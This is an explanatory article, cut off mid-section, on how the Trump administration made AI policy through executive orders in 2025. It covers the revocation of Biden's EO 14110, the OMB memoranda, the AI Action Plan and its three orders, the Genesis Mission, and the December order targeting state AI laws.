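# The Trump administration's use of executive orders to make AI policy in 2025

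## What is an executive order, and how did Trump's first ones end Biden's AI policy?

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration made most of its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by executive order and agency action rather than by statute. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI order, and three days later he ordered a new policy in its place. In July he signed three more orders alongside a White House document called the AI Action Plan. He signed an order on AI for science, the Genesis Mission, in November and one against state AI laws in December.

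Both Trump and Biden had already made AI policy by executive order. Trump opened his first-term AI policy with Executive Order (EO) 13859 in 2019. Biden signed his last AI order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), six days before he left office. It dealt with AI data centers.

Two White House officials led the work in 2025. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; in Trump's first term he was the government's chief technology officer. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which the press shortened to "AI czar". Kratsios still held his posts in November 2026, when Donovan (2026) disputed his views on research funding in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* Jay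 Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has taken over Sacks's AI portfolio; DiMolfetta (2026) reported his appointment in October 2026 in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

### What an order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research arm, points out that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or gives the president a general power to issue such orders. Presidents have issued them since George Washington, and the practice is beyond dispute. Disputes are about whether a given order has a legal source, which must be either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has delegated by statute. The president's control of the executive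 branch can support an order that merely tells officials how to do their jobs, but an order that puts a duty on a private company generally needs a statute.

In hard cases, courts use a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off the effects of a strike, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. The framework comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which has proved more influential than the majority's. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. When Congress has said nothing either way, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". Truman's order fell into the lowest category because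 Congress had set up other procedures for such seizures, none of which he had used, and in 1947 had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in emergencies.

A president cannot use an executive order to create an appropriation (money that Congress has voted for a stated purpose), and he can steer an existing one only as far as the statute behind it allows. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which restrict their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court struck the order down the next year in *San Francisco v. Trump*. As Richards recounts, the judges reasoned that only Congress has the power to spend, and that it had not allowed the president to attach his own conditions to the grants.

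An executive order also cannot displace, or "preempt", state law by itself. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not executive orders. An order can preempt state law only by carrying out a power that already has that force. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Presidents have the most latitude in foreign affairs, but the Court held that the memorandum had no legal effect because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given Bush the power he was using.

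Within those limits, a valid order has the force of law and stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but a later president can easily revoke it without a vote in Congress. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

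### What Biden had ordered

Biden signed EO 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023. Most of the order assigned tasks to agencies, with deadlines. For example, the Treasury was to report on how banks should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to keep people from designing a pathogen with AI and then buying the DNA to make it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the rules agencies follow when they buy and use AI, was to set minimum safeguards for government systems that affect people's rights or safety.

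In one part of his order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require any company developing a powerful general-purpose model (a "dual-use foundation model") to report to the government on its training plans, on who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

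Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, the other main threshold.

Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which is best known for letting a president prioritize defense contracts and allocate scarce materials, but also lets him collect information from industry. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a separate plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. Both statutes permit a president to act but do not require him to, so the reporting duties would last only as long as a president wanted them.

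### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, on January 20, 2025, in EO 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He later wrote in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* that he had rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. The AI order was item (ggg) on the list, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI. The list did not include Biden's order on data centers, issued six days earlier.

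Accounts of these events often credit the revocation to EO 14179, which Trump signed on January 23. The wording explains the mistake. In section 1 of that order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But no later section revokes anything, and section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump settled the matter himself in a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, which reported that EO 14148 had done the revoking. (He had to write because Biden's order had amended an older national emergency on cyberattacks, which stayed in force.)

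When a president revokes an order, the rules and guidance that agencies have already issued under it do not automatically end. In the first order, EO 14148, Trump directed the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under all 78 revoked documents. In the second, EO 14179, he ordered a separate review for AI, led by different people.

Section 2 of the new order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In section 4, Trump gave Kratsios's office, Sacks's office and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy. In section 5(a), he told the same three to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under EO 14110 and identify any that might conflict with the policy or obstruct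 it. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, and to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. In section 5(b), he gave OMB 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda to fit the policy: M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it.

The order's closing section is standard language that closely matches the limits described above. Agencies were to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order gave nobody a right to sue. Trump also did not require the findings of the section 5(a) review to be published, so the review's full effect is hard to trace. The work under section 5(b) is much easier to follow.

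### What the new memoranda ended and what they kept

OMB issued both replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that OMB coordinated with Kratsios and his office on the revisions.

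The requirements changed much less than the tone, though agencies are now to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and buy American AI where they can. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the old and new texts on AI use and found the same definition of AI and the same basic rule: for certain consequential uses, an agency must follow a set of minimum practices or stop using the system. Those practices still include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Each agency still needs a chief AI officer and a public inventory of its AI uses. Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", became one, "high-impact", which covers largely the same uses.

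The cuts mostly removed protections for individual rights and against discrimination. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or offer them a way to opt out. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. Biden's OMB had told agencies to reduce harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal, while the new text refers to effects that may violate existing law and asks for "appropriate mitigations". This is a bigger retreat than the wording suggests, because Trump rejected disparate impact in another 2025 order, EO 14281. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects without any intent, and it fits most complaints about algorithms. OMB also dropped election systems and a range of education uses from its list of systems presumed to be high-impact.

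Friedler worked on the Biden memo, which could bias her toward emphasizing its survival, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reached the same view after comparing both pairs of memoranda. It also covers purchasing, where OMB added a protection that Biden's version lacked: a vendor now needs an agency's express permission before it can use government data that isn't public to train AI it sells commercially.

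This continuity on paper may not carry over into practice, though. Agencies got another year, until April 2026, to make high-impact systems comply; Biden's deadline had been December 2024. A chief AI officer can still waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must now publish a summary of each waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

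Much of Biden's guidance on federal AI use survived even though Trump revoked the order behind it within hours of taking office. The main reason was law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI use, so Trump could rewrite Biden's memoranda but could not leave agencies without any. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to draw on the principles in EO 13960, an order from Trump's first term that neither he nor Biden rescinded. Staffing probably also played a part, since several officials, including Kratsios, had worked on federal AI policy before.

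The reporting duty for AI companies had no such support, and it ended with EO 14110. Trump addressed some of the same issues in June 2026 with EO 14409, under which developers may let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Unlike the earlier reporting duty, this review is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

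### The AI orders of 2025

The main AI orders of 2025 appear below, with Biden's last one for comparison. The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), cites EO 14179 in its opening lines.

| Date | Order | Subject | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 (Biden) | EO 14141 | Sites and power for AI data centers | Defense and Energy departments |
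| January 20 | EO 14148 | Revocation of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, including EO 14110 | Domestic Policy Council, National Economic Council |
| January 23 | EO 14179 | New AI policy, review of Biden-era actions, action plan | Kratsios's and Sacks's offices, national security adviser; OMB for the memoranda |
| April 23 | EO 14277 | AI education in schools | White House task force under the OSTP director |
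| July 23 | EO 14318 | Faster permits for data centers | Several, including Commerce, Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency |
| July 23 | EO 14319 | "Woke AI" in federal purchasing | OMB |
| July 23 | EO 14320 | Exports of American AI | Commerce Department |
| November 24 | EO 14363 | Genesis Mission | Energy Department |
| December 11 | EO 14365 | State AI laws | Justice and Commerce departments |

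## What did the AI Action Plan, its three orders and the Genesis Mission set in motion?

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had called for in EO 14179. The plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers removing regulation, encouraging open models, training workers and getting federal agencies to use more AI. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity they need. The diplomacy and security pillar recommends exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on what rivals can buy and guarding against AI-assisted biological weapons.

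The plan's recommendations bind nobody until an agency acts on them under its existing powers. Some agencies acted quickly. The plan proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate Chinese models, and it has since published evaluations of several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The plan also proposed a financial market where companies and researchers could buy computing power for immediate or future delivery, as traders buy oil. No federal version existed by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

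On the day the plan came out, Trump signed orders on three of its subjects. They covered what AI the government buys, how fast companies can build data centers, and the export of American AI.

### Buying "unbiased" AI

In EO 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", Trump used the government's power as a customer. When presidents impose conditions on federal contractors, they usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policy for economical and efficient purchasing. Trump mainly objected to diversity, equity and inclusion. One of his examples was an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

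The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

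Trump gave OMB 120 days to turn the principles into guidance. OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11, three weeks late. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

Suppose a company wants to sell an agency a chatbot that will answer the public's questions about benefits. The agency must ask it for four things:

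- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a channel through which users can report answers that violate the principles.

Since the public would use this chatbot, the agency might well ask for more. OMB's optional list includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), the kinds of output that the company's filters block, and the results of any tests for political bias. It also includes any changes the company made to comply with the rules of non-federal governments, including American states and foreign countries. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. How much a reseller can disclose depends on the developer's cooperation.

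Once the company has the contract, its main risk is termination. The agency can terminate the contract for default if it finds that the chatbot violates the principles and the company refuses to correct it. Under Trump's order, the contract must also make the company pay for removing the system. OMB told agencies to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment. That wording is meant to support termination, but it could also help the government sue a company that falsely certified its compliance.

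The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licenses and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The title of the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to contractors, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, reflects how far OMB had moved from policing answers toward collecting documents.

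Critics object that the terms are vague. OMB set no test for "objectivity" and no passing score, so two agencies could disagree about the same chatbot. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the principles but doubts that OMB can enforce them. Vendors run their own bias tests and choose how much detail to put in their model cards. Most of the big developers already had contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable" or, at the latest, before extending them. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency.

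Grok is also Hickok's main evidence that the administration applies the principles selectively. A coalition that included her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that Grok had promoted a "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration had imposed none, and it was still expanding its use of Grok. Her complaint that reports of bad answers mostly go to the vendor seems overstated, because OMB also required every agency to set up a process for its staff to report such answers.

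Another objection, on free speech grounds, is that federal contract terms could shape what the public's chatbots say, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the government. Trump argues in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. He has a good deal of legal support, since a buyer can specify what it wants and nobody has a right to sell the government a chatbot. But the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that the government may not use conditions on its money to control what recipients say outside the program it is paying for. OMB's version of the requirement probably complies with that ruling, because it covers only the product the agency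 buys and lets a vendor satisfy much of it by disclosure.

The two sets of critics want opposite things. Independent tests with a clear pass mark would address Hickok's objections, but they would bring federal officials closer to deciding which political answers a model may give.

### Faster permits for data centers

Trump's data-center order, EO 14318, relies on environmental and permitting statutes and on the government's control of its own land. It also revoked Biden's data-center order, EO 14141, which Trump had left in place when he revoked other Biden orders in January. The new order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly what 80,000 American homes use, and to the power lines, power plants and equipment that serve them. Such a project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of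 demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can also designate projects as qualifying.

Trump gave agencies ten days to identify the exemptions from environmental review that other agencies might borrow. Agencies are to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency got 180 days to write guidance on reusing polluted industrial sites. Trump also opened FAST-41 to qualifying projects. This program, which Congress created in 2015, gives large projects a coordinated public timetable for their federal permits but does not waive any of them.

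The first data center to receive FAST-41 coverage was an expansion by the developer QTS in Richmond, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. The Energy Department has also selected four sites on federal land for a first round of data center projects. At one of these, Savannah River in South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons complex, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply. As the Wilson Center points out, Amentum does not yet have a lease, and two projects with FAST-41 coverage do not show that permits now arrive any faster.

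Even fully successful federal permitting reform would have a limited effect, because many data centers stand on private land and need few federal permits. Local governments control zoning, and utilities decide when a new site can connect to the grid.

### Exporting the "full stack"

EO 14320 promotes AI exports through the government's existing commercial diplomats, export licensing system and lending agencies. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program to support "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers a foreign buyer everything from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. Commerce launched the program on October 21, 2025, the last day allowed, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

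Progress then slowed. Commerce accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, almost 16 months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and that the chosen packages receive faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

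The Export-Import Bank has started an initiative called ExportAI, and the Development Finance Corporation has described how it could support data centers and power plants abroad. But a referral does not guarantee a loan, and in August the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment tied to any package.

It is also hard to tell how many of these exports would have happened without the program. Five months before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The program was originally meant to export the full stack, but in a second phase, which opened on November 30, companies can seek support for a single deal without offering the full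 stack.

### The Genesis Mission

Four months after the plan, Trump signed EO 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train models on federal data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

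The order needed little new legal power, since the department already runs 17 national laboratories. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission day to day, and Kratsios has general leadership of it across the government. Trump set these deadlines for the energy secretary:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
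| February 22 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments |
| August 21 (270 days) | "Seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability on at least one challenge |
| November 24 (one year) | Send the president a first annual report |

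The 270-day demonstration is the most concrete of these, and two of the department's presentations could count as it. On June 24, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation Developed Using AI* (2026) presented a test vehicle that its laboratories had designed using AI and two supercomputers. They had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. The agency called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said producing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. On July 22, a month before the deadline, the department presented the platform itself in a full hotel ballroom in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a video, shown after several delays, in which a user picks a model, generates an access key and starts work.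 Some in the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was recorded and not live.

On a loose reading, the department met the deadline, because Trump asked the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" a capability, and only if there was money for it. But the test vehicle mainly shows that the laboratories can design hardware with AI and their own supercomputers, and a recorded video is weak evidence that outside scientists could already use the platform. Neither the NNSA's announcement nor FedScoop's account mentions an "initial operating capability".

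The department has moved faster on awards. It opened a $293 million competition in March and announced 278 winning teams at the July event. Most of the awards were small, though one nuclear energy project received $60 million over three years. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) put the new awards to larger teams at $159 million.

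Some of the mission's money came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, before the order existed. The act gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to start building models with industry. Trump's order repeatedly makes tasks "subject to available appropriations", so any other federal money has to come out of what Congress votes for the agencies involved. This has already caused friction, and in Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

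Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports much larger sums for the mission, with more than $5 billion committed by about 15 agencies and $2.5 billion by companies. The agencies' figure is a pledge, not a new appropriation, and the companies' contributions include computing time and access to models.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November Congress had enacted neither figure, and the department was running on stopgap funding at the previous year's levels, due to expire on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted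 it as its own.

### Counting what got done

The White House said the AI Action Plan had more than 90 recommendations. The Wilson Center, a research institute chartered by Congress, counted 103 and checked the government's progress on each as of August 27, 2026. It found that agencies had completed 7, partly implemented 54 and were working on 9. It could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public evidence.

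Because the test requires public evidence, agencies get no credit for work they keep private, and some of the 33, particularly those on national security, may be further along than they look. But a recommendation counts as completed once an agency has produced the public output the plan asked for, whether or not that output has had any effect. The Wilson Center also gives little detail on how it distinguished partly implemented recommendations from those in progress, so the headline figure, that a majority of the plan (61 of 103) is at least partly done, is best read as a rough count of official activity.

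Most of the evidence behind that count is documents and procedures: guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces and site selections. On the power grid, the Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for upgrades to transmission lines, and federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. The Wilson Center found no sign yet of new transmission capacity or shorter waits to connect. The General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, negotiated access to commercial AI for other agencies, but congressional auditors found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. On biological risk, agencies still rely on the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders, developed under Biden's EO 14110. The audit found no government-wide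 replacement with the enforcement the plan had requested.

The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford, has produced some of the clearest results. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. But the National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, also under Biden's order, so the plan can be credited only with continuing it.

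The Wilson Center praises the plan's strategy and blames the slow pace of construction on how hard it has become to build anything in America, rather than on the administration. This makes its main finding more persuasive. It found that the administration's record is strongest on recommendations a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker on those that depended on construction, appropriations, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. It concludes that much of this second group "will not be achievable through unilateral executive action alone".

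## Could an executive order stop states from regulating AI?

Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws after Congress had twice declined to pass a law blocking them. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before, according to a letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing the state-law moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, failed. Supporters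 then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out of the text they released in early December.

An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, and EO 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, voids none. Companies doing business in Colorado or California had the same legal duties after he signed it. Trump could, however, tell federal officials to sue states, threaten their grants and look for existing powers that might preempt their laws.

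### From the leaked draft to the signed order

A draft of the order leaked on November 19. Bullock (2025) analyzed it within a day in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. He updated his analysis after the signing in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) and found the signed order almost identical in substance to the draft.

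The tone of the opening changed most. The draft criticized Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to create safety protocols. It also dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order criticizes only Colorado's law and does not mention catastrophic risk. Bullock read the deletion as a small sign that the administration might not target SB 53, though he still thought it probably would.

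The signed order has an exception for child safety, which was added after a draft that did not mention children. In section 8, Trump asked Sacks and Kratsios to write a legislative proposal that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. The exception limits only that proposal, and the sections on lawsuits and grants have no similar exception.

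Commentators disagreed about how much this matters. Some on the right said that federal agencies would leave child-safety laws alone whether or not the order required it. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Bullock doubts that this policy would last, because states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety laws. He is clearly right about the order's wording, which does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, and the administration could drop its promise at any time.

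A case in Minnesota shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a child-safety law. The state bans AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the ban. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Many parents would call the ban a child-safety law, although it also protects adults.

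### What Trump told each agency to do

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Make states with those laws ineligible for some BEAD money | March 11 | Rules still missing on September 30 |
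| 5(b) | All agencies | Decide whether they can put similar conditions on other grants | None | No sign of withheld money as of mid-June |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws | 90 days after Commerce names the laws | Waiting for Commerce as of June 22 |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed in July |
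| 8 | Sacks and Kratsios | Write a legislative proposal | None | Published in March |

Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that only the Justice Department had acted on time. Commerce and the FTC had missed their March 11 deadlines. Commerce's delay did the most damage, because the BEAD restrictions apply to states whose laws Commerce names, and the FCC's 90 days do not start until Commerce names them.

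### Suing the states

Section 3 directs the task force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with Trump's AI policy. That inconsistency is not a legal ground for striking down a law, so the department would need another. Trump suggested that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt others, and that the attorney general might find some "otherwise unlawful".

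The commerce argument rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025, relying on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court said that courts can strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argues that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, promise large safety benefits but are unlikely to deliver them.

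The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The Supreme Court let the ban stand. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the dormant commerce clause is mainly a rule against states deliberately favoring their own businesses, and the leading state AI laws generally do not do that. The Court also rejected a rule that would make state laws almost automatically invalid if they control conduct in other states. This weakens Trump's complaint in the order that states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

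Supporters of the argument can reply that *Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, and that four justices would have let the pork producers' claim go forward. But *Pike* is a poor match for AI safety laws. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state purely to benefit Arizona's growers, and the Court noted that this was not a safety law. To strike down the RAISE Act on this theory, a judge would have to decide that New York's legislators had misjudged how much safety it would bring. Bullock thinks that unlikely, and he seems right. He expects the argument to work only against an unusual law, such as one that exempted a state's own developers.

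He was also skeptical of the claim that federal regulations already preempt state AI laws, since there are few federal AI regulations. Any company facing serious costs from a state law could sue without the Justice Department's help.

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers and users of AI systems for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions to take "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful discrimination. Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the case. In its press release, the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026). It did not rely there on the commerce clause.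 Bullock had doubted that the department would find a strong new theory for attacking state laws broadly. The equal protection argument is new but narrow, since it does not obviously apply to safety or transparency laws like SB 53.

Jung counts Colorado as the task force's first win. On the day the department stepped in, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. But the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file after the state had finished writing its rules. The order's role in the case is also unclear. Colorado's was the only state law Trump named in the order, but the department did not answer when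 a reporter asked whether the suit was part of the work he had ordered, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

In both Colorado and Minnesota, xAI sued first and the department followed. Jung expects the department to have a harder time in cases it starts alone. Each suit can also deal with only one law.

### Threatening grants

Bullock thought the grant provisions had more potential to change states' behavior than anything else in the order. The main target is BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, such as telehealth, job training and digital literacy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, cut construction costs in 2025 and expects about $21 billion to be left over. Trump told NTIA to deny non-deployment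 funds to states with "onerous" AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The legal limits on this are uncertain, but a ruling on transport grants gives some idea of them. Under an earlier Trump order against "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the Transportation Department required everyone receiving its grants to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. A group of states sued. In November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island held the condition unlawful because the statutes behind the grants did not authorize it, the department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act by acting arbitrarily, and the condition violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

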